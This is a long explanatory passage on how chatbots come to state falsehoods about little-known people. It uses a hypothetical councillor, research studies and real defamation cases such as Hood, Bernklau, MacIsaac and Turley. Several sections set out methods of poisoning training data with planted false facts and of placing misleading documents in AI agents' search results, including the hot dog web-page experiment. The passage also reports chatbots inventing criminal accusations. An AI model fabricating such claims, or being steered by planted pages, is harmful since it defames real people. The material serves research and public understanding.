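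Anthropic reports that this suppression can also misfire without any interference, when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The familiar name switches off the refusal, and Claude then produces a plausible but untrue answer. This fits Orhan's finding that models can recognise a sentence they cannot recall. However, Anthropic traced individual prompts in a single model, and says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation. The work does not estimate how often such misfires happen.

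The familiarity signal helps only if the model acts on it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve newer models from four families on 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and on 240 invented ones. For the largest model in each family, a classifier reading the model's internal activity before it began its answer scored the real name above the invented one in 86% to 93% of pairs. Yet three of these four models never refused in 1,600 answers each. The fourth, Gemma-4-12B, refused 52% to 64% of the time for real people but 3% of the time for cities.

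### Which details does the model invent?

Once a model starts to answer, it has to make up any detail it needs but doesn't know. It may pick the most famous option. *Popular but Wrong* (2025), a study of such errors, gives the example of a model that doesn't know who directed a film and names a better-known director. The study reports that 40% to 70% of models' wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, but about 50% would be expected if popularity played no part.

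A better comparison is *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which tested models on questions about scientists, each with two candidates. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of all the questions but only 45% to 57% of those that models got wrong, so fame wasn't leading models to choose the wrong person. The study attributes the errors to associations between a person and an institution, award, role or field, which can override the detail in the question that rules the person out. A model describing the councillor might similarly add details common among councillors, such as a seat on the planning committee. Most of these would be harmless but could still be false.

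The type of fact also affects whether a model invents an answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) used 3,000 made-up subjects, so the models could not have learned anything about them. Across four models, invented answers were more common for relations that are more "linear", meaning that one simple rule converts the model's internal representation of the subject into the answer. The correlation was about 0.68 after controlling for the length of the names and prompts. A chatbot might therefore decline one question about an unknown person and invent an answer to another.

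### Are half-recognised names at greatest risk?

Anthropic's account suggests that people whose names a model half recognises could be worse off than complete unknowns. The chance of a false answer is the chance that the model answers, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong when it does. As a name becomes more familiar, the model should answer more often and make fewer mistakes when it answers. The table uses made-up numbers to show how these two trends could make false answers most likely for names of middling familiarity.

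| Name | Chance that the model answers | Chance that an answer is wrong | Chance of a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Half recognised | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Well known | 99% | 5% | 5% |

False answers are most likely for people the model barely knows only if it usually declines to answer about names it doesn't know. If it always answers, false answers are most likely for the unknown names.

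Models that always answer tend to be more accurate about better-known people. Brzezinka sorted the real names into ten groups by Wikipedia page views and had another model judge the answers. Bielik-11B, a Polish model that never refused, was right 6% of the time about the least-viewed group and 68% of the time about the most-viewed. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a similar trend in Llama-3-8B, which made errors in 95% of answers about the least popular subjects and 48% about the most popular. But errors that drew on the model's real associations with the subject rose from 1% to 14%. These errors may be more believable, so a lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean less harm.

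For models that can refuse, the evidence is mixed. Li and Shi found that refusals were common for little-known groups and close to zero for the best-known, which fits the hypothesis. But in *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of invented names.

Brzezinka also tested Gemma-4-12B on a separate set of athletes, and this test gives the most direct evidence. The model refused to answer for about 24% of the well-known athletes, 81% of the obscure real ones and 64% of the invented ones. If the model half recognised the obscure athletes, the hypothesis predicts fewer refusals for them than for the invented ones. It refused more often for the obscure athletes, although with 42 names in each group the difference could be chance.

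It's also possible that the model didn't know the obscure athletes at all and half-recognised the "well-known" ones. On the larger set of names, only about 25% of Gemma-4-12B's answers were right even for the most-viewed group. If its accuracy on the well-known athletes was similar, it gave false answers for more than half of them and for at most 19% of the obscure ones. This calculation is only suggestive because it combines two different sets of names, but it shows why page views are a poor measure of how familiar a name is to a particular model.

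Brzezinka's measurements of internal activity offer some support for the hypothesis. In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the familiarity score separated real names from invented ones but hardly changed with popularity. An obscure real person could therefore score almost as high as a famous one, which is when a misfire seems most likely. In the models with extra Polish training, the score followed popularity more closely. People whose language makes up little of a model's training text may be more exposed to this problem.

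Other studies found different patterns, though none measured false answers about real people. *HalluLens* (2025) tested whether models treat invented things as real, and they did so least often when the question involved a place of middling frequency, a dip rather than a peak. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a medical concept was and how often models invented a code for it. But it counted concepts in hospital discharge summaries, which may be a poor guide to how often they appear in training text.

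Researchers have not yet measured whether models invent details most often about people they half recognize. That would take a chatbot that can refuse to answer, real people ranging from unknown to famous, and separate counts of refusals, true answers and false ones. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name that was neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, which excluded the half-recognized people. The mechanism makes it plausible that these people are at greatest risk, but that is still a guess.

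With only five pages mentioning the councillor, a model may not recognise her name at all, unless it resembles someone else's. The models in *When the Text Is Silent* reliably matched slightly misspelt names to the public figures they resembled. If the councillor's name is one letter away from a better-known politician's, that politician's fame could stop the model from refusing to answer, and it might then describe the wrong person.

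## Can one erroneous article decide what a model says?

One article is very unlikely to determine what a chatbot says about the councillor from memory, but it can easily do so if the chatbot searches the web, especially when the user asks about what the article got wrong. A claim has to appear many times in the training data before a model can recall it, whereas a search gives the model the whole article just before it answers.

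### One article in the training text

According to Fouilhé and colleagues, developers trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A 500-token newspaper article would be about one part in 72 billion of that text. In experiments by Lu and Zhang and by Orhan, one exposure was too few for reliable recall, so a single report of the councillor's resignation might at most make the claim familiar to the model.

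Copying can change this. News agencies supply the same story to many newspapers (syndication), and blogs and aggregator sites copy or rewrite what newspapers publish. Removing duplicates won't catch the rewritten versions, so the same error can still appear many times in the training data. The people who rewrite a story may not have checked it, so twenty versions may all repeat one reporter's mistake.

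### When the training text contradicts itself

If the newspaper prints a correction but some copies of the original article stay online, the training text contains both versions. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours the true version when both appear equally often.

The models learned from mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the mistakes were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, while smaller models showed no preference for it on the main set of problems. When all the mistakes followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got about 49%, and its share stayed near 50% in models of up to 3 billion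 parameters. The correct solution had a slight advantage over one false rule, which changed only the first step of a calculation, and Krestnikov can't explain why. In a test on Wikipedia paragraphs, the models also showed no preference for the true version when half the text had consistent substitutions, such as Japan for every mention of France.

Frequency had a much larger effect. When the false rule produced 60% of the solutions in the training text, the model ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs. At 80%, this rose to 90% of pairs.

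Learning mathematics in these experiments is very different from learning a newspaper story, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. If anything, correct answers should be easier to learn in mathematics, because the same few rules produce every correct solution. Nothing else in the training text implies that the councillor stayed on as a trustee, so no comparable pattern would lead a model to favour the correction. If four sites carry the resignation and one carries the correction, a model that remembers either version will probably remember the resignation.

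A model may also retain both claims. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half had one biography each, and the other half had two that disagreed about one detail, either the person's university or employer. The researchers trained four small models on the biographies, then asked for the detail and recorded each model's provisional answer at every layer (one step in the model's processing). They compared these models with versions trained on only one biography per person.

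In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, confidence rose steadily in both versions of the model until about layer 40. After that, it kept rising in the version trained on only one biography but fell in the version trained on two, as probability moved to competing answers. The other three models followed the same pattern. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate parts of a model may store the competing facts.

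Researchers could sometimes switch a model from one version to the other by replacing the activity of a single late layer with that of the model trained on only one biography. Depending on the model, this worked in 21% to 67% of cases for the invented people, but only 14% to 43% for facts about real subjects. If commercial models behave the same way, a correction in the training text would add a competing account without erasing the resignation story. The version a user gets could then depend on how they word the question.

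### How many documents does it take to plant a false fact?

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues planted false facts in a model. They had another model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Another was that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022.

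The experiment used 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The model typically began to answer in line with the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. With 40,000, it repeated most of the claims, applied them in related tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually maintained them in response to a second model's counterarguments.

No local news story appears in thousands of versions, but a claim about an obscure person might need far fewer to take hold. Most of the planted claims had to displace something the model had already learned, such as the usual temperature for baking a cake. A model has learned almost nothing about the councillor that could conflict with her resignation. The claim is also plausible, since trustees do resign, and plausible claims take hold much more easily. The probability the model assigned to a false claim beforehand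 explained around 60% of the variation in how well the claim took hold.

Slocum and colleagues planted false claims in a smaller model and trained a detector to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. The detector caught most of the false claims, but none of those about events after the model's training data ended. Those claims were the most like hers, because nothing the model had read contradicted them. A plausible falsehood that nothing contradicts may therefore look just like real knowledge inside the model.

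However, the experiment made planting easier than in practice. The documents made up half of the text in a short final round of training, whereas pretraining would scatter a few articles among billions of others. The smallest set was 500 documents, so the study can't show what a few dozen would do. Lu and Zhang's experiment is a better guide to small numbers, because their models also had nothing to unlearn about the invented people. Going by their results, dozens of exposures seem a more realistic guess for the councillor than thousands, but one would still be far too few.

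Slocum and colleagues' results also suggest that repeating a document can have much of the effect of adding new ones. When they used fewer documents but repeated them more often, keeping the amount of training the same, the more plausible claims took hold about as well. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all. If pretraining works the same way, a story repeated on obscure blogs could influence a model as much as one repeated in national newspapers.

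### One document among the search results

A chatbot that searches the web doesn't need to remember the article. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how often a misleading document changes the conclusion of a deep research agent, an AI system that plans a series of searches, reads the results and writes a long report. They worked as follows:

1. They took 100 research tasks from an existing test set and had a model devise a specific false conclusion for each. They then checked by hand that every conclusion was false.
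2. The model wrote documents supporting each false conclusion. These imitated research papers, news articles, blog posts or social media posts, and named realistic-sounding institutions of high, medium or low authority as their source.
3. Five models with web search checked the documents. The researchers kept only those that all five judged misleading, which left 5,933.
4. They added some of these documents to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each agent with three different models.
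5. They counted how many of the final reports endorsed the false conclusion. A report that only mentioned it, or argued against it, did not count.

No report reached the false conclusion without misleading documents, but 54.7% did with just one. Adding more made little difference, with the figure at 59.5% for two documents, 61.0% for three, 60.3% for four and 58.3% for five. The 0% result is unsurprising because the falsehoods were too specific to reach by accident, but it confirms that the planted documents caused the errors.

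The position of the documents in the search results hardly mattered either. Agents adopted the false conclusion 66.2% of the time when the documents came first and 64.5% when they came last. Pushing an inaccurate article down the results may not help much if the agent still reads it.

Timing mattered most, followed by the style of the document and the authority of its source. The figures below are averages across the six combinations of agent and model, with up to three misleading documents available.

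| Condition | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| **Style of document** | |
| Research paper | 61.0% |
| Blog post | 53.0% |
| News article | 44.0% |
| Social media post | 37.5% |
| **Authority of source** | |
| High | 61.0% |
| Medium | 57.7% |
| Low | 46.2% |
| **When the document first appeared** | |
| In the first search | 40.5% |
| In later searches | 44.2% |
| Just before the agent wrote its report | 85.5% |

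Misleading documents did less damage when the agent found them early, probably because it still had time to find something that contradicted them. More searching would do little to help the councillor, because it would turn up only her other four pages, none of which mentions a resignation.

The researchers also tested a commercial product, Gemini Deep Research. They couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the misleading documents as files and left its web search on. With one document, it adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports, a lower rate than for the open-source agents. With three, the rate was 54%, but it was 8% when all three came from low-authority sources.

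The tasks were not about people. One asked how to model an electric field around a catalyst, and the false conclusion was that a piece of chemistry software had a new feature for it. The documents were also unusually likely to mislead a model. Their writers were told to pack them with relevant terms and to state the false conclusion in the search preview, and the documents didn't have to compete for a place in a real search engine's results. The 54.7% therefore estimates what happens once a well-targeted document is among the results, not how often an ordinary mistaken article would appear there.

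Even so, an article about the councillor's resignation could easily influence what a model says, because it contains her name, the charity and the word "resigned", and few other pages compete with it. It would fill the kind of data void that Alyukov and colleagues described.

### Why checking helps only some of the time

The models in these agents could recognise the misleading documents. All three were among the five that had checked the documents in advance, and they had judged every one misleading. They failed when the document was one of many things to read during a longer job.

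Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. The first was an instruction to treat whatever the agent found as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. The second was another agent that checked each important claim in the finished report.

| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion, by model |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
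| Second agent checks the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

With one of the three models, using both defences worked less well than using either alone. The researchers think this may be because the second agent searched the same pool of pages and could find the same misleading documents. A second agent checking the councillor's resignation would have the same problem, since the only page about it is the faulty article.

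The instruction to verify looks more promising for her. An agent strictly following it would omit the resignation or mark it as uncertain, because only one newspaper reported it. But her vote on the playing field also appears on only one page, and that report is accurate. For people with few mentions, requiring two independent sources would remove much true information along with the false.

### The hot dog champion

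In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested whether one web page could change what chatbots told the public. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain describes spending 20 minutes writing an article for a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The article put Germain first and cited the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which does not exist. Some of the other competitors were real reporters who had given permission, and some were invented.

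Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). The claim spread too fast to have come from training, so the systems must have found the page by searching.

Germain also made up some traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. During an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host searched for the best hula-hooping traffic cops. Google's AI Overview named two of the invented officers and described their acts.

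This is the clearest real-world evidence that one page can determine what a chatbot says about a person. But it comes from one reporter, Thomas Germain, who gave no count of how many questions failed and picked a topic with no competing pages. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed a flat line for search interest in it. "Who is Thomas Germain?" would have been a much harder test, because many other pages cover his work. For the councillor, the equivalent of the hot dog question is whether she has ever been involved in a scandal.

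A later attempt to copy the trick failed. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published an article claiming the title, but the AI tool still named Germain as champion. Germain told Scientific American that the most likely reason was the number of other pages that now repeated the original claim, including a few blog posts and the BBC article, even though it described the claim as untrue. If he is right, reporting that a claim is false can help keep it in circulation. The first page on a topic no one has covered would also have an advantage over later ones, including a denial published months after an accusation.

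### What changed after the experiment

In May 2026 Google updated its spam policies to say they cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. Sites that break the rules can rank lower in search results or disappear from them. Google's spokesperson called the edit "a clarification, not any change in approach", according to Germain's follow-up article, *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026). Germain replies that Google had already described its efforts against AI spam in 2025, but the hot dog page worked almost a year later.

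Google's answers may have changed too. Ray (2026), in *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors*, observes that Google now seems to cite companies' pages without necessarily recommending those companies, so a company that publishes a list ranking itself first may only help the rivals on it. Gadget Review's *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* reports that AI Overviews leave out obvious self-promotion but still cite manipulative pages. The search expert Harpreet Chatha compares Google's efforts to "playing whack-a-mole", because marketers switch to subtler methods.

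In *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that the FBI alleges an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to pose as an NFL player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

None of these changes would do much for the councillor. A filter for self-promotion is meant to catch pages that praise their own authors, and spam rules target people who try to manipulate search results. But the newspaper that reported her resignation made an honest mistake on an ordinary news site, the kind that a search engine should normally rank well.

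### Why rare subjects are more exposed

A model's memory can act as a check on a page that contradicts it. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied how well this check works by giving models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asking for the country's capital. They paired every country with every other country's capital to build about 63,000 prompts.

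Models gave the false capital more often for countries that were rarer in the training text. Larger models relied more on memory, but this improvement appeared first for common countries and later for rarer ones. Models were also less likely to repeat a false capital if it was a frequently mentioned city, such as Beijing, than if it was an obscure one, such as Palikir.

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and found that the country's frequency had a clear effect in 17 of 31 models. The larger Qwen3 models, which showed no such effect, may have been trained on so much text that they learned even the rarest capitals well. That wouldn't protect the councillor, because far more has been written about every country than about her.

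The researchers also tested the models without a false statement in the prompt. Some of the smaller models couldn't name the author of a single book in the test. When those models repeated a false author from the prompt, they had no learned answer to use instead. Most models probably have no learned information about the councillor either.

When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, all 31 models followed the false information more often. The typical increase was 19 percentage points, and the largest was 57. A newspaper article elaborates in the same way, giving the resignation a date, a reason and perhaps a quotation from the charity.

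### Whose version wins when sources disagree?

If the charity published a statement that the councillor had never resigned, a search could return both the statement and the article. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how models handle such conflicts. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place, product or organisation, and attributed each table to an invented source. Then they measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer.

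Overall, the models favoured government sources most, newspapers next, and private individuals and social media users least. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations, accounts with more followers, and claims with a named source over claims without one. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it could work against the councillor if she denies the story on her own social media account, because the models favour newspapers over social media users. A statement from the council or the charity regulator would probably carry more weight.

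Repeating a claim could overturn this order, but attributing it to more people made little difference. When two social media users gave one answer in separate tables and a government source gave another, all 13 models shifted to the social media answer. The same thing happened when both tables came from the same user. But when the researchers put both users' names on a single table, the models stayed with the government source.

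This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that extra misleading documents hardly mattered. The difference may be that Schuster and colleagues always included a source with the opposite answer, so repetition could change which answer the model gave. In Zhu and colleagues' study, one document that answered the question directly was often enough to mislead the model, so additional documents had less effect. For the councillor, copies of the faulty article may do little extra harm while nothing contradicts it, but they could outweigh a correction once one appears.

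Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Additional training worked better. For one small model, Gemma-3-4B, training combined with an instruction about credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences between sources. The models had to pick one of two answers without reasoning first, so the results may differ for a chatbot that can reason and describe both versions.

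### When there is only one source

Ranking sources helps only if there is more than one to choose from, and the councillor's other pages don't provide an alternative to the article. Even the charity's list of trustees doesn't resolve the question, because the list is undated and could be older than the article.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, examined what models do when the only relevant source is untrustworthy. They invented 600 government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and asked a factual question about each, such as an agency's annual budget. They gave the model one untrustworthy document containing an answer, such as fan fiction or an anonymous conspiracy theory, along with 15 irrelevant web pages. They told the model to ignore any source that wasn't clearly trustworthy and to say "I don't know" if it lacked reliable information.

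Every model gave the untrustworthy answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so close to 100% of the time. Yet the models could identify the better sources when asked directly, and they did much better when a second, reliable document gave a different answer. So they could use source quality to choose between answers, but they often failed to reject an untrustworthy answer when it was the only one they were given.

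Models that reason before answering did better than those that don't, but larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones from the same family. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and Google has since replaced it several times, so current models may well do better. The test also used sources that a careful reader would not trust for an agency's budget.

The councillor's case is harder, because a local newspaper is normally a good source on local charities. A model could pass this test perfectly and still repeat the claim about the resignation. A careful person who read the same five pages would probably believe it too, though they might notice that only one newspaper had reported it.

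## How have people been wrongly accused, and how common is it?

The councillor's case starts with a newspaper's error, but in four of the best-known real cases, newspapers had either reported the story correctly or never published one. ChatGPT described a whistleblower as one of the criminals he had exposed. Microsoft's Copilot attributed defendants' crimes to the reporter who had covered their trials, and Google's AI Overview attributed another man's convictions to a musician. ChatGPT also invented a sexual harassment complaint against a law professor, along with a newspaper article about it. None of the four could have prevented the accusation by getting a web page corrected, because no page had made it.

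### The wrong role in a true story

In 2005 Brian Hood discovered that Note Printing Australia, the central bank subsidiary where he was chief financial officer, was bribing foreign officials. He reported it, and nearly a decade of criminal proceedings followed. The Supreme Court of Victoria commended his courage, according to Wilding (2024).

By early 2023 Hood was mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reports that members of the public told him ChatGPT was naming him as a guilty party in the scandal. According to Crikey, his lawyers said ChatGPT's answers described him as guilty of charges over bribes to officials in Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Nepal. Hood told The Courier, a regional newspaper, that the answers also listed a 30-month jail sentence for him. They ran to five or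 six paragraphs, some of them entirely correct, so a voter who checked the names, dates and places in those paragraphs would have found nothing wrong.

Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the first step in an Australian defamation claim, on 21 March 2023. OpenAI replied only after several reminders, in what Hood called "a pretty aggressive, non-cooperative way", and relied on a small disclaimer on its website. It also changed ChatGPT. The newer version began to describe his role correctly, and the older one returned an error message when users asked about his past.

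Those changes reduced the damages Hood could expect, and a trial would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars, so he dropped the claim. Wilding adds that it would have been hard to prove that anyone other than the first user had seen the answer, or at least enough people to justify substantial damages. Hood still benefited, because the publicity told many people what he had really done.

Martin Bernklau covered trials at the Tübingen district court in Germany for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Copilot to see how it presented his articles. According to heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, Copilot answered that a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau had confessed in court to abusing children and was remorseful. Other answers described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a cheat who preyed on widows. Each description fit a defendant in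 a case he had reported on.

According to a German television report, available in translation on the video platform alugha, another answer described a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker named Martin Bernklau. The ages 54 and 37 conflict, but a user who saw only one of these answers would have had no reason to notice. When Bernklau asked whether he was really a convicted father, Copilot confirmed it and expressed regret that someone with such a past had a family. It also gave his address, phone number and directions to his home.

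The authorities turned down Bernklau's criminal complaint because no real person had written the answers. A data protection office then contacted Microsoft and the claims disappeared, but Copilot was producing them again about three days later. Microsoft pointed to its terms of use, which exclude liability for Copilot's answers, and Bernklau hired a lawyer. By September 2024, Microsoft had prepared a fixed response to questions about the case, explaining the error and clearing him, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024).

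In that article, the computing lecturer Simon Thorne attributes the error to training. Bernklau's name appeared beside words about abuse and fraud for years, he argues, so those became the most probable words to follow it. That may be right, but Copilot also used Bing's search results, as the founder of alugha pointed out in the television report. Directions to someone's house seem more likely to come from a search than from what a model retained from training. Copilot may have retrieved Bernklau's court reports and mistaken his byline for the name of the accused.

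Either way, the articles were accurate, so the newspapers had nothing to correct. Thorne suggests that a permanent fix would mean removing Bernklau's name from his own work, which is a lot to ask of a journalist. heise warns that lawyers, judges and others whose work brings them close to crime could have the same problem. The councillor could too, even if the newspaper corrected its article, because the page would still contain her name, the charity, the missing money and a resignation, and a chatbot could still say that the wrong trustee resigned.

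### Another person's record

Ashley MacIsaac is a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, who has won a Juno, one of Canada's leading music awards. In December 2025 he learned that Google's AI Overview was describing him as a sex offender. According to rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026), MacIsaac said the overview claimed he had been convicted of sexual assault, internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. He has said the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name.

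Ashley MacIsaac found out about the AI Overview's error because of a concert he was booked to play on 19 December for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. The First Nation cancelled the concert after members of the public complained, citing the AI Overview, according to *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy* (Stoddard, 2026). It later apologised and admitted that an AI-assisted search had "mistakenly associated you with offences unrelated to you".

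A Google spokesperson said that AI Overviews change often and that the company uses such mistakes to improve its systems, according to Global News. It is unclear whether Google apologised. MacIsaac said in December that it had, according to The Canadian Press (2025), but he denied this in his statement of claim two months later. He sued in Ontario for $1.5 million, arguing that Google should be no less liable for its software than for a human spokesperson. The case ended with a notice of discontinuance on 29 July 2026, Powless (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, so no court ruled on that argument.

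MacIsaac's long public career evidently wasn't enough to prevent confusion with a man who shared only his surname, although a large public record should make it easier to tell two people apart.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, measured how easily models mix people up when the names match completely. They took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list subjects that share a name, and called the collection AmbigBio. On average, each name had 4.6 Wikipedia subjects. They then did the following:

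1. For each name, they retrieved five 100-word passages from Wikipedia. These covered about 2.2 different people with that name.
2. They told a model to write an accurate biography using only those passages, with citations.
3. They split the biography into single facts.
4. They scored the facts in two ways. The ordinary score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports for anybody. For the stricter score, they grouped together all the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, matched each group to the Wikipedia page that fitted it best, and counted only the facts which that page supported.

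The two scores can differ a lot. Llama-13b-chat wrote a biography of "Dick Hanley" that combined the birth date of a swimmer born in 1936 with the death date of an American football figure who died in 1970. The ordinary score was 100% because each date is correct for one of the two men, even though the combined biography matches no real Dick Hanley.

Three human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

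| Model | Facts true of anyone with the name | Facts true of the person described | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT did best because it usually wrote separate biographies for separate people. Llama-13b-chat nearly always wrote what looked like one person's biography, using facts from 1.7 people on average. It scored higher than Tulu on the ordinary measure but lower on the stricter one, because it copied accurate sentences but often failed to separate them by person.

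Citations don't prevent this kind of error. If a chatbot attributes a namesake's fraud conviction to the councillor and links to the court report, a resident who follows the link will find a real report with the right name in it. The scores also don't measure how serious an error is. If a chatbot gives nine true facts about the councillor and adds the namesake's conviction, the ordinary score is 100% and the stricter one is 90%. Both scores would be the same if the tenth fact were the namesake's birthday.

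These models are now very old, and current ones probably separate namesakes much better. But the test was easier than the web in one respect, because Wikipedia labels people who share a name, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", and Chiang and Lee left those labels in. Local news stories about two women of the same name in different counties have no such labels, and one story may not mention a county at all. MacIsaac's case shows that the problem persisted in late 2025, at least in a system that summarises search results for the public.

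In a 2024 automated version of the test, a Llama model scored 86.4% on the stricter measure, barely above the 86.0% scored by a model about one-fifth its size. When a model wrote about only one of several people in the passages, it chose the one with the most-viewed Wikipedia page 45% to 55% of the time. Having a famous namesake therefore doesn't reliably keep a less famous person out of the answer, and a model can merge the two into one biography.

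### An accusation with no source

Jonathan Turley teaches law at George Washington University. In spring 2023 a fellow lawyer, Eugene Volokh, emailed him. For his research, Volokh had asked ChatGPT for a list of legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone, and Turley was on it. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal* (2023) reports that the answer accused Turley of making suggestive comments to a student and trying to touch her on a class trip to Alaska, and cited a March 2018 Washington Post article.

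Hardly any of this was true. Turley has never taught at Georgetown University, where the answer placed him. He has never taken students on a trip to Alaska or anywhere else, and no student has accused him of harassment, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?*. The Post searched for the article but could not find it. Three of the five examples that Volokh received appeared to be false and cited non-existent articles in the Post, the Miami Herald and the Los Angeles Times.

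The Washington Post found one article from March 2018 that mentioned Turley, in which he talked about a former law student, Michael Avenatti. The invented story also included Turley, the Post, March 2018 and a former student. ChatGPT may have built the accusation from fragments of real coverage, or the overlap may be coincidence. In either case, Volokh made an error more likely by asking for the names of offenders, because an answer that named nobody would have looked like a failure.

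Turley described the episode in a newspaper column. When the Post put the same query to Microsoft's Bing, it repeated the accusation and cited that column as proof, according to *It's not a lie, says generative AI*, an article by the law firm Clayton Utz. Thomas Germain similarly saw the hot dog story keep circulating after the BBC described it as untrue. The law firm's human-written article warns readers about this kind of mistake but repeats ChatGPT's false claim that Turley was at Georgetown.

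404 Media reports that users later discovered OpenAI's response when they asked ChatGPT about Turley and it stopped with an error message.

### Why counting cases misleads

Cases like these are a very poor measure of how common false accusations are, because the person described seldom sees the answer, and false answers that nobody notices aren't counted. Hood found out from members of the public, MacIsaac from a concert organiser who confronted him, and Turley from Volokh, who wrote to him. Bernklau found out by asking Copilot about himself after seeing an advert for it. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely accused of killing his own children, had also asked about himself.

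A false chatbot answer is harder for the person described to discover than a newspaper error, which everyone who buys the paper can see. Usually only one user sees the chatbot's answer, and the same question may produce a different one the next day. The person described can't search for answers that other people received, and a resident who is falsely told that the councillor has resigned is more likely to vote for someone else than to telephone her.

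People who do discover a false accusation still have to decide whether to make it public. The Courier quotes Hood saying that whoever sues a big technology company "will have to have the financial backing to take it on". That favours people with money and firms that can show lost business. The plaintiffs in a 2026 Munich ruling were two publishers that Google's summaries had falsely linked to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). In the United States, one of the first people to sue was a radio host. A town councillor mentioned on only five web pages could easily have a stronger grievance but no case that a lawyer would take.

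The number of known cases is roughly the number of false accusations multiplied by the chance that the person finds out and the chance that they then go public. Known cases can therefore give a distorted picture of who is falsely accused. As a hypothetical example, if prominent people discovered half of the false accusations against them and went public about half of those, one in four would become a known case. If less prominent people discovered 5% and went public about 10% of those, only one in 200 would. Ten known cases in each group would then mean 40 false accusations against prominent people and 2,000 against less prominent people.

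Known cases can also make the problem look bigger than it is. Reporters choose the most shocking examples, and lawyers, academics and journalists then retell them for years. *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) uses Hood, Turley and the American radio host as its examples of reputational harm, and all three cases date from 2023. Readers who keep seeing the same three may think that new cases appear regularly. Chatbots have also changed a good deal since 2023, so even a perfect count of that year's accusations would be a poor guide to how often they make them now.

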